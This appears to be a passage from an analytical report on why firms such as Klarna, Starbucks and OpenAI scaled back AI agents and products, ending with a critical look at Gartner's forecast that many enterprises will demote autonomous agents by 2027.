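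Klarna said its AI agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff by the third quarter of 2025, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). An analyst at the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers, while Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. Both could be true if the AI mostly handles simple questions.

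In May 2026, Starbucks confirmed that it had dropped an AI tool for counting stock after about nine months, according to *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026). Sources at the company had told Reuters that the tool often miscounted or mislabelled items. One shift supervisor said it became less accurate over time and required stores to rearrange their storage. The supervisor also said that, because of the errors, stores did not receive enough of the products they were running out of. The tool did not serve customers, so the case is only a rough parallel to a chatbot.

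Low use and the cost of running the app seem to have mattered more for Sora. Its downloads fell from over three million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February 2026, according to figures cited by IBTimes UK. OpenAI told Engadget that it was closing the app as demand for computing power grew (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI could make better use of the same chips for other products.

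On the day it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI said it would shift its shopping service from handling purchases towards helping people browse, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart had found shoppers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when it sent them to Walmart's website.

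Better guardrails would not have prevented these decisions. They can also make a commercial withdrawal more likely, because they raise the cost of each conversation and turn away some legitimate customers. Firms now examine such costs more closely. In *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (ITPro, 2026), Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that interest in AI agents was still accelerating, but deployments without tangible value would be hard to sustain.

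Sinch's 74% should not include rollbacks made for commercial reasons, since the survey asked about governance failures. But the boundary between the two is vague, so a manager who withdrew a chatbot because its poor answers annoyed customers might well report "brand risk".

### Gartner's forecast for 2027

Gartner predicted in May 2026 that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous AI agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. It attributes these gaps to firms applying the same controls to every agent, whatever the agent can do. At the bank, strict approval rules might make an agent that only reads out branch opening hours too slow to be useful, while light rules might let another agent change addresses without enough supervision.

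Gartner proposes four levels of autonomy, each with its own controls. Agents at the lowest level only read and summarise information. Agents at the second level recommend actions, those at the third act with human approval for every action, and those at the highest act alone within set limits. The forecast covers restrictions as well as full withdrawals. For example, the bank could demote its agent by requiring approval for each address change.

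The explanation is plausible, but the 40% figure is an analyst's prediction, and the press release gives no data or method for it. A year earlier, Gartner (2025) made a similar forecast that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. But that forecast was about projects rather than firms, and many of the projects were experiments that had never reached customers.

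In Sinch's results, 46% of all respondents reported a rollback by early 2026. That figure covers only customer communications at large organisations, while Gartner's 2026 forecast covers enterprises in general but only autonomous agents, so neither figure can confirm the other.
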